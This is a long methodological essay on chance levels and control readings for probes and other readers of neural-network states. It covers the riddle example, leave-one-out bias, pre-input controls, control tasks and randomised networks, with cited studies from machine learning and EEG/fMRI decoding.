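When each answer is correct several times instead of once, subjects can still gain by keeping track of used answers, but they gain less. The usual ESP deck has five symbols on five cards each. Diaconis and Graham give 5 expected hits without feedback, 6.63 when the subject is told whether each guess was right, and 8.65 when the subject sees each card after guessing. *Guessing about Guessing* (2020) states that, for decks in general, the best strategy when every card is shown is to name the type with the most copies left. For a fixed number of symbols, the extra hits grow roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so their share of the total shrinks as the deck gets longer.

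A poor shuffle combined with full feedback raises scores far more than either does alone. With a well-shuffled deck of 52, a player who is shown each card after guessing it gets about 4.5 right on average. After a single riffle shuffle, the best possible average is about *n*/2 + 0.8√*n*, or roughly 32, according to Liu (2019) in *On card guessing game with one time riffle shuffle and complete feedback*. *Guessing Strategies for Shuffling Machines* covers a machine with one shelf, which puts each card at random on the top or bottom of a pile. A player who simply names the card that follows the one just shown gets 39 right on average. An experimenter who presents the riddles in nearly alphabetical order and corrects the reader after each answer makes the same kind of mistake.

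Unlike a linear probe with fixed weights, a language model can use feedback, which it receives whenever the experimenter puts several riddles into one conversation and corrects the answers. In the most extreme case, the experimenter puts the other eleven riddles into the prompt as solved examples to show the model what to do. The model can then find the twelfth answer by picking the city that no example has used, so even a score of 100 per cent would not be evidence about the states.

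If the subject has already received feedback during the experiment, the results can be corrected with Diaconis and Graham's *skill scoring*. For each guess, the experimenter works out the probability *p*ᵢ that it would be right, given the feedback so far. The skill score is the number of hits minus the sum of the *p*ᵢ. In their example, a subject guesses 14 out of 20 cards correctly from a deck of ten red and ten black, with feedback. If the analysis ignores the feedback, the expected number of hits is 10 and the *p*-value is 0.058. The sum of the *p*ᵢ is 11.05, so the skill score is 2.95, which is 1.32 standard deviations above zero and corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.09. Comparing the 14 hits with 12.30, the expected number under the best strategy, would be too strict for a subject who was not using that strategy. In the riddle experiment, a reader that had seen the other eleven answers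 would earn no credit for answering the last riddle correctly, because its *p*ᵢ would be one.

Without feedback, a reader can still keep track of its answers and use each city only once. If the states contain no information, this doesn't raise the expected score, because every strategy without feedback is expected to get one answer right. It changes only the spread of scores around 1/*N*.

Elimination does help a reader that can identify some of the cities. Suppose it can identify *k* of the *N* answers and can tell these apart from its guesses. If it guesses the rest independently from the full list, its expected number of hits is *k* + (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If it distributes the unused cities among the remaining riddles, the expected number is *k* + 1. The difference is *k*/*N*, which is always less than one hit. With twelve cities, a reader that can identify seven gains 0.58 of a hit, and one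 that can identify eleven gets the twelfth by elimination. This distortion is small and cannot produce a positive result when the reader can identify none of the cities, but it matters if the experimenter wants to say which cities the states identify. Running each riddle in a fresh session prevents both kinds of elimination.

### Trained probes and scores below chance

A set in which each answer occurs once suits a lens or a language model, which needs no labelled riddles, but not a probe that has to be trained and tested on the same set. In *leave-one-out cross-validation*, the usual way to do both with a small dataset, the experimenter holds back one item, trains on all the others, tests on the item held back, and repeats this for every item. When the Venice riddle is held back, the training data contain only the other eleven cities, so the probe cannot learn what a Venice state looks like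 and instead learns that Venice is never the answer. The same happens to each city in turn, so the probe scores zero even if every city can be identified perfectly from the states.

A milder form of this fault affects sets with many examples per answer. In a set of ten "yes" items and ten "no" items, holding out a "yes" leaves nine "yes" and ten "no" for training, and holding out a "no" leaves the reverse, so the held-out answer is always the rarer one in the training data. A classifier that predicts the more common training label is therefore wrong on all twenty items, although a constant guess would be right on half of them.

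*A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) describes this failure using 150 irises, fifty from each of three species. A classifier that predicts the most common species in its training data should be right a third of the time, but leave-one-out cross-validation gives it 0 per cent. Because every fold gives the same result, the estimate also looks perfectly stable. When Kohavi trained on a random two thirds of the flowers and tested on the rest, the score averaged only 21.68 per cent over 500 splits.

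Regularisation pulls a probe's predictions towards the average of its training labels, especially when the features carry little signal. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random features and random labels, where the AUROC should be 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard choice for linear probes, averaged 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 0.48. Because the training average depends on the held-out label, it can also inflate a score. With ten items of each kind, the training data are 47 per cent "yes" when the held-out answer is "yes" and 53 per cent when it is "no". A rule that outputs minus the training average therefore ranks every "yes" above every "no" and gets an AUROC of 1 without using the features.

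A score well below chance is thus more often caused by a faulty split than by anything in the network, and a score near chance may mean that the split has cancelled a weak signal. Austin and colleagues reanalysed 49 public datasets and found a median AUROC of 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 after correcting the imbalance. The correction also removes a random training item with the opposite label to the held-out item, so that every training set has the same mix of labels. On random data, it brought logistic regression back to about 0.5.

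Holding back groups with the same mix of answers also works, but only if the mix is exact. When Austin and colleagues held back five items at a time, the AUROC averaged 0.50 where the share of positive labels was a multiple of one fifth, and was below 0.45 where it was 10, 30 or 50 per cent. With several classes, the simplest rule is to hold back an equal number from each. In *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, a brain-imaging study with forty trials for each of four numbers, the researchers held back three trials of every number at a time and trained on the other 37. For the cities, the experimenter could write four riddles about each, train on three per city and test on the fourth, so that every test set would be a balanced answer set of twelve.

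Crossed designs need the same care, because when each context is balanced, a random split can unbalance the training and test data in opposite directions. Suppose a set of true and false statements includes ten about India, five true and five false. If a random split puts four of the true ones and three of the false ones in the training data, one true and two false statements are left for the test. If a probe learns the slight link between India and truth in the training data, that link will be reversed in the test data. Splitting the true and false statements within each context in the same proportion avoids the problem.

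Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, warn that traditional experimental designs combined with cross-validation can produce accuracies that are inflated or below chance. They recommend running the same analysis on the design variables, on control data and on simulated data. For the riddles, the experimenter would replace each state with random numbers, or with the wording and number of the riddle, and keep the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the result were 0 per cent instead of 8.3, it would reveal the fault before it affected the conclusion.

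Another remedy is to train a probe that turns a state into a vector and compares it with an embedding of each city's name, instead of learning a separate row of weights for each city. The probe can then score cities that were never correct answers in its training data. The experimenter might train it on riddles about forty other cities and test it on the twelve. The twelve should not appear as candidates during training either, because the probe would learn to avoid names that appear only as wrong answers. This design solves the missing-class problem, but it gives the probe a second source of information, the candidates' embeddings.

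### When the candidates carry the answer

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much that second source can matter. Its experiments test whether a language model that chooses between two paths holds information about the path it does not take. Each input, called a *world*, describes a small graph in text, in which actions A and B lead into separate branches that end in rewards. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, replies with A or B. Sion took the model's state at the last token before the reply and used a probe to identify the second node on the branch the model was about to reject.

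The probe scores each candidate *c* by combining two vectors. The *query* comes from the state *z*, and the *key* *e*(*c*) represents the candidate:

*s*(*c* | *z*) = *z*ᵀ*UV*ᵀ*e*(*c*)

The matrices *U* and *V* are the trained part. In the first experiment, the keys were averages of the model's input embeddings for the tokens in each node's label. Sion chose them because an embedding without context cannot contain part of the solution. There were six candidates, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both worlds, so nominal chance was 1/36, or 0.028. The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs that Sion had kept sealed until the procedure was fixed, while a baseline with seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195, so the preregistered test failed.

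The keys were at least partly the reason. Using his development data, Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even nodes that the prompt stated outright. He replaced each key with the model's state when it reads that node's label in the prompt. With these contextual keys, the probe identified the rejected node in up to 82 per cent of single worlds and about 69 per cent of pairs.

Two controls cast doubt on what this improvement showed. Contextual keys can absorb information about the graph, and a control that received only the keys and the model's choice could identify some nodes on the chosen branch perfectly, without any state from the moment of decision. The task also allowed elimination. Only two nodes were at the second level, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen one also identified the other. A control that worked by elimination was right about both worlds in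 81.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 68.8 per cent for the probe. The probe's accuracy therefore could not show whether the state held anything about the rejected branch itself.

Sion then rebuilt the task so that neither the keys nor elimination could give the answer. On the rejected branch, the path now forks into two chains of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The probe has to identify which of the two nodes after the fork leads to the reward. Each world has a partner in which two lines of the description exchange their starting nodes, so that the two chains swap roles. The model's choice, the candidates and the label counts are the same in both worlds. Sion had to lengthen the dead ends because earlier versions let a reader find the answer by counting labels.

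In what Sion calls the *late* condition, the changed lines come after the places where the keys are read. With causal attention, the keys cannot depend on later text, and Sion checked that they were identical bit for bit in all 1,000 pairs. This makes a crossed design with two answers, in which the same choice, candidates and keys appear once with each answer. A deterministic reader that receives only these must give the same answer in both worlds of a pair, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.5, as in the argument about fixed guesses with *N* = 2.

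The bound applies to accuracy over single worlds, but Sion first planned to measure the proportion of pairs in which both answers were right and compare it with 0.25. That figure assumes that the two predictions are independent. A probe that changes its answer whenever the lines change, but in a random direction, gets both worlds right half the time and both wrong otherwise, so it scores 0.50 without any information about the correct answers. In a simulation of this case, the test against 0.25 gave a false positive every time. Without information, accuracy over single worlds averages 0.5 however the predictions depend on each other, so Sion switched to that measure before collecting the data. He tested it by randomly flipping the signs of the average results for each family of related worlds, which reduced the false-positive rate to about 2 per cent.

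His first run gave 0.479 in the late condition. This result was uninformative because the probe also failed a positive control, which tested it on information known to be present. It identified the first node on the chosen branch only 40 per cent of the time, when 80 per cent was required. In a second run, with more training data and a different layer, it reached 88.6 per cent. The main results of that run were as follows.

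| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation of the chosen branch (positive control) | 0.756 | 174 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, identical keys (late) | 0.521 | 141 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, keys free to differ (early) | 0.703 | 118 |

The late result is not distinguishable from 0.5 (*p* = 0.18). In the early condition, the changed lines come before the keys are read, so the keys can reflect which chain leads to the reward. The keys alone do not seem to explain the score, since a reader with only the keys got 0.445 and the best of three simpler controls got 0.517. Sion concludes that the query and the keys work together in the early condition, which leaves open how much the state before the reply contributes.

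He does not claim that the model holds no information about the rejected branch. The rebuilt task was exploratory and used only one model and one kind of probe. He estimates that a follow-up with 600 families would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02. The evidence against the earlier interpretation is stronger, because elimination alone could beat the 69 per cent score on pairs that had looked like access to the rejected path.

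For the riddles, the keys can reveal the answer if the list of cities comes after the riddle. The network's state at the word *Venice* can then draw on the whole riddle, so a probe that uses this state as a key may find the answer already encoded in it. If the list comes first, every riddle has the same twelve keys, and a probe given only the keys makes the same guess each time and scores 1/12.

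## A control reading taken before the network has seen the input

A balanced answer set limits what a reader can score without the state, if the experiment runs as planned. The *pre-input control* checks this by giving the reader a state that cannot contain the answer. Suppose the network's prompt always begins "Here is a riddle about a city." and then gives the riddle. For the main reading, the experimenter takes the state at the last token of the riddle. For the control, the experimenter gives the same reader the state from the same layer at the full stop before the riddle, with the same question and the same list of twelve cities. The correct answer is still the city the riddle describes.

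Each riddle then has two readings, which should differ only in the state. The order of the riddles, the reader's instructions and anything left in its conversation from earlier items should stay the same. If the experimenter tidies the reader's prompt before running the control, the control can miss a fault that affected the main reading.

### What causal attention guarantees

Call the text before the riddle the *prefix*, *P*, and the riddle *R*. Under causal attention, the network computes the control state *S* from *P* alone, so changing *R* cannot change *S*. In terms of mutual information,

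I(*S*; *R*) ≤ I(*P*; *R*)

The state therefore can't contain more information about the riddle than the prefix does. If every riddle follows the same prefix, neither contains any.

The riddle can't influence a reading taken before the network has seen it, but that reading can still predict the answer. For example, a prefix that includes "Riddle 4 of 12" reveals the city if the riddles follow the order of the city list.

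With identical prefixes, *S* is the same vector for all twelve items. A deterministic reader, such as a linear probe, a lens or a language model that always gives its most probable answer, therefore names the same city every time. In a balanced answer set, that city is correct for only one item, so the score is exactly 1/12, whereas most baselines vary around their expected value. A score even one answer higher or lower shows that something other than the state changed between items.

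If a language model samples its answers, the number of hits can vary between runs. When it picks city *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, the expected number of hits is still one, but the variance is 1 − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ². A model that picks all twelve cities equally often gets none right in 35 per cent of runs and two or more right in 26 per cent. It is better to turn sampling off for this control.

The control score also depends on how balanced the answer set is. On the earlier set of forty riddles, it would depend on which city the reader repeats, and it would match the best constant guess only if that city were Paris.

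The repeated answer is worth recording because it may be the reader's default output when it extracts no information from a state. Suppose the repeated answer is "Paris", and the reader also outputs "Paris" for all five riddles it gets wrong in the main reading. Its correct answer to the Paris riddle is then weak evidence. Leaving that riddle out changes the result from seven out of twelve to six out of eleven.

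### Faults that the control can find

The experimenter can compare the control states before looking at any scores. If all the prompts share one prefix, every number in these states should match. Differences in the last digits can come from rounding, because software may add numbers in a different order for prompts of different lengths. Larger differences usually mean that the code took the state one token too late, or that the tokeniser joined the end of the prefix to the start of the riddle. Running the prefix once by itself and reusing the state avoids both problems, but it would hide a mistake in how the code counts positions.

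If the states are equal and a deterministic reader still doesn't score 1/12, the fault is on the reader's side.

| Result of the control | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Most answers are right | The reader's prompt contains the riddle or its answer |
| The answers improve from item to item | The reader remembers earlier items and their corrections |
| The answers follow the riddle's number | The order of the items predicts the answer |
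| A trained probe gets none right | The split leaves the held-out city out of the training data |

Some faults change the answers without raising the expected score. For example, if a reader retains its earlier answers and uses each city only once, the experimenter may have to look at the answers themselves to notice.

### Prefixes that vary between items

Prefixes can vary because the prompts use several templates, list the candidates in different orders before the riddle, or announce a topic. The network's states before the riddle then differ, and the control, besides testing the procedure, measures how much of the answer the reader can get from those differences.

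Suppose the network's prompt has a question that fits the kind of city, such as "Which port is this?", before the riddle. The control state can then contain information about the question's wording, which was enough for a score of 25 per cent in the earlier example. If the control also scores 25 per cent, the experimenter should compare the main score of 58 per cent with 25 per cent instead of 8.3 per cent. If the control scores 8.3 per cent, this reader did not use the wording, but another might.

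If the main reading uses a trained probe, training a second probe on the control states, with the same labels and the same split, is a stronger test than reusing the first. States at the end of a riddle differ from states before it in many ways unrelated to cities, so the original probe may score badly on the control states even if they contain a useful cue.

Neither probe can detect cues inside the riddle. In Kazei's test of questions about events after a model's training cutoff, the cue was the year, which appeared in most of those questions. A reading taken before the question would not have detected it, and an experimenter using only that control would have credited the probe with its full 36-point lead over a constant guess.

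### A control that cannot fail

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, object to treating controls of this kind as evidence. They studied models that answer questions about video, and asked whether a model's states show if the frames so far contain the evidence needed to answer the question. If the question is which object a person will pick up, for example, the evidence is missing until the hand reaches the object. They used timestamps to label stretches of video as ready or not ready, and trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the prompt.

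One of Ben-Ami and colleagues' controls reads the same token, the last one, at layer 0, before the network has processed anything. It reads a different position from a pre-input control, but the logic is the same. The state at layer 0 is just the token's embedding, which is the same for every video, so the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.500. They report this figure but write that the control "cannot fail and should never be offered as evidence on its own".

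The objection applies equally to a pre-input control with identical prefixes. The control score is 1/12 whether the network solves every riddle or ignores them all, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

The video data also show that such a control can miss a strong timing confound. In one version, every not-ready stretch came from before the evidence appeared, and a classifier that knew only the time reached an AUROC of 0.950. The layer-0 reading at the last token was 0.500 in that version too. When Ben-Ami and colleagues took not-ready stretches from both sides of the evidence, the time-only score fell to 0.527. The table gives the results for that version across seven models.

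| Reading | AUROC | Could it have differed from 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Last token at layer 0 | 0.500 | No |
| Shuffled labels | 0.467–0.506 | Yes |
| Time in the video | 0.527 | Yes |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.514–0.651 | Yes |
| Image embeddings at layer 0 | 0.579–0.683 | Yes |
| Probe at the last token, best layer | 0.733–0.905 | Yes |

The image embeddings are the most useful comparison, because they measure what can be predicted from the images before the language model processes them. The probe beat this baseline in every model. Ben-Ami and colleagues also plot the probe's score by layer. The score starts at 0.500 and peaks between half and four fifths of the way up the network. They infer that the signal appears only after the network has combined the video and the question. The starting value doesn't support this inference, because the state read at that point wouldn't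 contain even the video's brightness.

Their crossed design supports it better. It pairs two questions about one video with two stretches of that video, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. Every stretch is therefore ready for one question and not ready for the other, so a predictor that ignores the question must score 0.5. The probe reached 0.727 on 1,208 of these sets, and changing only the question reversed its reading in 66.1 per cent of pairs. The forced score of 0.5 is informative here because predictors based on rival explanations of the main result, such as brightness or elapsed time, would get that score on the same data. A constant control state doesn't rule out any explanation that involves the input.

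This control can still expose mistakes, because it is guaranteed to pass only if the data and code are as the experimenter believes. Ben-Ami and colleagues also read the tokens for the answer options at layer 0, where the score should again be 0.500. On two datasets they got 0.507 and 0.485. Those datasets mix questions with two and four options, so the state, which was supposed to be constant, varied with the number of options.

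A larger departure from chance came from the way the data were split for cross-validation. One experiment used cooking videos with recoloured objects pasted in, and asked two questions about the same frames, one about an object that was present and one about an object that was not. The image embeddings are identical and the labels are opposite, so the AUROC should be 0.500. But the cross-validation held out objects, so the two cases could land in different folds. The probe was then tested on frames it had seen in training, now with the opposite label, and its AUROC was 0.069. Keeping each pair in the same fold brought it back to 0.500. Getting the expected score on such a control provides no information about the network, but any other score is strong evidence of a fault in the experiment.

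### Slots that the network has not yet read

A control can also use states that vary from item to item but hold no information about the answer. Dingeto (2026) did this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* with small eight-layer transformers he trained on 120,000 synthetic stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A program chooses the values at random from fixed lists. Dingeto took the layer 4 state after the network had read the name, place and object but before it reached the activity and ending, which he calls *unread* slots.

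His reader is a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. A verbaliser turns the state into a sentence, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from that sentence. Training rewards a close reconstruction, whether or not the sentence is true.

The verbaliser fills all five slots, including the two that the network has not read. In a test on 400 stories, 102 of its 800 claims about the unread slots were true. That is 12.75 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight possible values of each slot. For the three slots that the network had read, 467 of 1,200 claims were true, or 39 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The same verbaliser, using the same states, beat chance only where the state could contain the answer. Causal attention alone did not guarantee chance-level accuracy on the unread slots. If the program had tended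 to pair certain activities with certain places, a good verbaliser could have used the place to predict the activity.

The words in an unread slot can still carry information about the state. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false claims, which he calls *private codes*. For example, a verbaliser might write "paint" for every story set in a forest and "juggle" for every story set in a market. The reconstructor, trained alongside it, could then recover the place from the activity, even if the activity was wrong.

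In Dingeto's second scenario, a marketplace, the customer, shop and item come before the reading point, and the payment and outcome come after it. He reports that one code there occupied a slot the network had not yet read. His worked example from the story scenario also contains such a code. The verbaliser wrote that Mia "goes on to paint" when the story has her juggle, and changing "paint" made the reconstruction worse.

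To check that the codes were private, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's sentences. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected the reconstruction after the swap, so the drop was not simply the result of a worse reconstructor.

A pre-input control should measure whether the reader's answers are correct. An experimenter who measures only whether the answers depend on the network's state, or how well the state can be reconstructed from them, could get a positive result even though the network has not read the input.

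To fix this, Dingeto trained the network itself, using added classifiers that predict the slot values from the state. These classifiers recovered nothing about the unread slots in any run, and the private codes disappeared. The verbaliser still produced 800 claims about the unread slots, of which 94 were true. Linear probes that could abstain when their confidence was 0.9 or less did so in all 800 cases. These counts come from one scenario and one run, but they suggest that the false claims arose because the verbaliser always fills every slot.

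Dingeto also describes a control that scored too high. In a separate test on a public reader for Qwen-2.5-7B, he scored probes against the state from the next row of the dataset, expecting a chance-level score. The score was 0.163 because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. When he shifted by half the dataset instead, the score fell to chance.

### Networks and prompts without the guarantee

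In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, the state at the full stop before the riddle can draw on the whole riddle. A probe might decode the answer, Venice, as easily from that state as from the one at the end, so a high control score would not indicate a fault. The same is true of some models that generate text, because they read the prompt without a causal mask and apply one only to their output. To get a state free of the riddle, the experimenter can run the prefix alone or replace the riddle with a blank, but the network then processes a different kind of input from the one in the main reading.

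Even with a causal mask on attention, later input can sometimes affect earlier states. Some networks contain several sub-networks, called experts, and select each expert's tokens from the whole sequence. Adding a riddle can then change which experts process the full stop before it. A simple check for any such effect is to swap one riddle for another and compare the states before it.

The mask also doesn't block clues about the input that appear earlier in the context. A system prompt might say "The user will ask about a city with canals", and a document title or a solved example can reveal just as much. In chat systems that summarize earlier conversation, the summary may describe a riddle that appears again later. To be safe, the experimenter should take the control reading before the first token at which any two items differ.

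Processing the states after the network has run can also undo the guarantee. Suppose the experimenter centres the data by subtracting from each state the average of all states in the same prompt. That average includes the states at the riddle's tokens, so the centred control state contains information about the riddle. If the prompts have identical prefixes, comparing their control states after this step would reveal the problem.

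### Baselines before a stimulus in brain decoding

Neuroscientists run a similar control by trying to decode a stimulus from brain activity recorded before it appears. The order of events replaces the causal mask, since brain activity can't depend on an unpredictable picture before it appears. However, processing the recording can introduce such a dependence into the data.

Researchers often apply a high-pass filter to EEG recordings to remove slow drifts. Van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort, in *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data*, found that this can produce statistically significant decoding at times when brain activity cannot be the source. A high-pass filter effectively subtracts a moving average from the signal. If that average includes later samples, the response to a stimulus leaves a trace of opposite sign in the recording before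 the stimulus. In real and simulated data from a memory task, they reported false decoding with cut-offs as low as 0.1 Hz in the 2019 preprint and 0.05 Hz in the 2021 journal version.

The reversal may also explain some scores below chance. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* suggests that filtering may be largely responsible for the below-chance results that often appear when researchers train a decoder on one moment of a trial and test it on another.

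Baseline correction, another common step, can hide the artefact. It subtracts the average signal before the stimulus from the whole trial, which brings the signal before the stimulus close to zero and can move the false pattern into the rest of the trial. A chance score before the stimulus is then little more informative than the forced 0.500 at layer 0. Van Driel and colleagues instead estimate the slow drift with the events of each trial masked out, and they add that clean recordings with strong signals may need no filtering.

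The order of the stimuli can cause a different problem. Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, re-examined a study that had used EEG to identify which of forty image categories a person was viewing. The study reported 82.9 per cent accuracy, where nominal chance is 2.5 per cent. Each of its six participants saw all fifty images of a category in one block, at half a second per image, and the training and test images came from the same blocks. EEG signals drift slowly, so a classifier could recognise the block instead of the image.

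When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the images in random order, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave all the images in each randomly mixed block the same arbitrary label. Without the filter that removes slow drift, a classifier could predict these labels almost perfectly.

Li and colleagues' results on the original data are less decisive. Filtering out slow signals reduced accuracy from about 93 to 32 per cent, which is still thirteen times nominal chance. Training on five people and testing on the sixth gave chance performance, but brains differ enough that a decoder might fail on a new person for other reasons. Defenders of block designs reply that the new recordings were too long, which made the drift worse. Li and colleagues did record each run in one session, whereas the original study used four shorter ones. Even so, the test with arbitrary labels shows that a classifier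 can score very high without any information about the image.

A reading taken just before each image would probably have exposed the problem, because the signal at that point already reflects the block. The riddle experiment would have the same fault if the experimenter put several Venice riddles in one conversation, followed by several Paris riddles. The network's state before the fifth Venice riddle could contain information from the previous four, and a pre-input control would detect Venice there.

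### When the network chooses the answer

In the riddle experiment, the correct answer is fixed before the network reads anything, whereas in other experiments the probe is meant to predict what the network will choose. If the experimenter asks a network to name any city, the state before the reply is one of the causes of the choice, so an early reading above chance may reflect a real inclination. The same applies to the probes Cox and colleagues used to predict a model's answer before it wrote out its reasoning.

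With one fixed prompt and no sampling, the network names the same city every time, so a constant guess is always right. With sampling, its choices vary, but the random draw happens after the network has computed the state used for prediction. If the network names Venice 40 per cent of the time and no other city as often, no method of predicting the choice from that state can have an expected accuracy above 40 per cent. A state can help to predict the choice only when the prompts vary. The choices are also unlikely to be equally frequent, so 1/*N* is no longer the right chance level.

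A successful early prediction can be hard to interpret, as a debate about human decisions shows. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a 2008 experiment by Soon and others in which people in a brain scanner chose to press a left or right button and reported when they had decided. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that patterns of brain activity predicted the choice with 55 to 60 per cent accuracy up to seven seconds before the reported time of the decision.

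Lages and Jaworska objected in 2012 that people's choices depend on their previous choices, so the scanner might be detecting a trace of the last decision instead of the start of the next. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, measured this dependence in the original data. People switched buttons about 65 per cent of the time. A rule that used only the previous choice predicted the next one with 64 per cent accuracy, and with 62 per cent in a second experiment where people chose between adding and subtracting.

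The rule therefore scored higher than the brain decoder, without using any brain data. Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the decoder worked on activity combined over whole runs and the rule on single choices. But their result still means 50 per cent is too low a baseline for a predictor that has access to the previous choice.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, tested the objection more directly. If the decoder was detecting traces of the previous choice, it should identify that choice better than the next one. Suppose it identifies the previous choice with accuracy *a*, and people switch with probability *s*, whether or not the decoder is right. By assuming a switch each time, it would predict the next choice with accuracy

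*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.647, predicting the next choice with 60 per cent accuracy would require decoding the previous one with 84 per cent accuracy. When Soon and colleagues relabelled the data with the previous choices, they found no decodable information, and accuracy was significantly higher with the original labels.

This makes it unlikely that the early signal is simply a trace of the last choice, though the group whose result was in dispute ran the test, and each run contained only about ten choices. It also does not explain how the signal arises. Soon and colleagues accept that brain activity in one trial must depend in some way on the trial before. The signal could be a bias toward one option that earlier choices helped to produce, rather than a record of those choices.

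The relabelling test would be less useful for a language model that makes several choices in one conversation. The earlier choices are in the text, so attention can retrieve them, and a reader would probably find them in the state whether or not they explained its predictions. The experimenter can instead run each choice in a new session. This removes the history completely, which is impossible with a human participant.

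## Random labels, text baselines and untrained networks

A pre-input control scores the same 1/12 even if the network only stores the riddle and the probe works out the answer because it has learned to associate boats and tides with Venice.

To test premises 3 and 4, the experimenter keeps the probe and replaces something else: the labels, the probe's input, or the network.

### A random label for every word

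Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can score by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the state for one word of a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. The states come from ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers. The control task has four steps.

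1. List every distinct word in the corpus. Each is a *word type*.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, using roughly the same tag frequencies as the real task.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same states to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

To succeed, the probe has to identify the word from its state and output the tag memorised for that word. This memorisation also helps on the test sentences, because each word keeps the same tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

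Ordinary label shuffling gives each occurrence its own random label. Nothing the probe memorises carries over to the test data, so the probe's score falls to chance however much it can memorise. Shuffling can still reveal faults in the procedure. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, recommends it because a pipeline that succeeds on random labels usually has a leak in how it standardises the data or divides them into folds.

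Hewitt and Liang's figures, in per cent, show how much probes can differ in memorising ability while agreeing on the real task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity, probably because a probe needs fewer examples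 to learn a general rule than to learn a separate tag for each word.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task gave each word type one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Three simple rules may be easier to learn than English syntax, so the negative selectivity doesn't mean that the states lack grammatical information. For the same reason, an experimenter should not compare selectivity across tasks.

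Applying the method to the riddles requires assigning the random labels to something that recurs across riddles and is more specific than the answer. If each riddle gets its own random city, the control is ordinary shuffling, because no riddle occurs twice. If each city swaps names with another, the probe can learn the new names as easily as the old ones, so selectivity is zero whatever the states contain.

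One solution is to write ten clues for each city, use each clue in several differently worded riddles, and label each clue with a random city. The ten Venice clues then have labels spread over the twelve cities, and the most common label usually covers only two or three clues. A probe that could detect only that a riddle was about Venice would get few of these labels right. A much higher score would show that the probe can recognise individual clues and memorise a label for each.

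### Control accuracy on a randomised network

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained probes on the network's states, then reset its weights to random values and trained the probes again. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the reset would not change it.

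Two of the probes are ordinary classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer. The third, the prompting probe, puts 200 trained vectors in front of the input, and the network itself outputs the tag, with its weights unchanged and no separate classifier.

| Probe | Trained network, real tags | Trained network, random tags | Selectivity | Random network, real tags | Random network, random tags |
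|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The prompting probe ranks last by selectivity but first by the random-network control, because on the random network it learned little more than to give the most common tag, which is right 12.58 per cent of the time. Control accuracy was also lower for every probe on the random network than on the trained one, and for the prompting probe it fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network's states as well as on the probe, probably because a trained network's states make it easier to identify the word.

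The objection changes how selectivity should be interpreted, but the control is still useful. An experimenter needs to know how much a probe can memorise from the states under study, and control accuracy on those states measures that. The figures do show that selectivity can differ between two networks, or two layers, because one of them makes words easier to identify, so it is better to report both task accuracy and control accuracy than only the difference.

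The random network is also a questionable test of the prompting probe. The 200 vectors work through the network's own layers, so randomising those layers may disable the probe as well as scrambling the states. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation and call for further study. In the trained network, where experimenters would use it, the probe could still learn arbitrary tags for about three quarters of the words.

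### Replies from information theory

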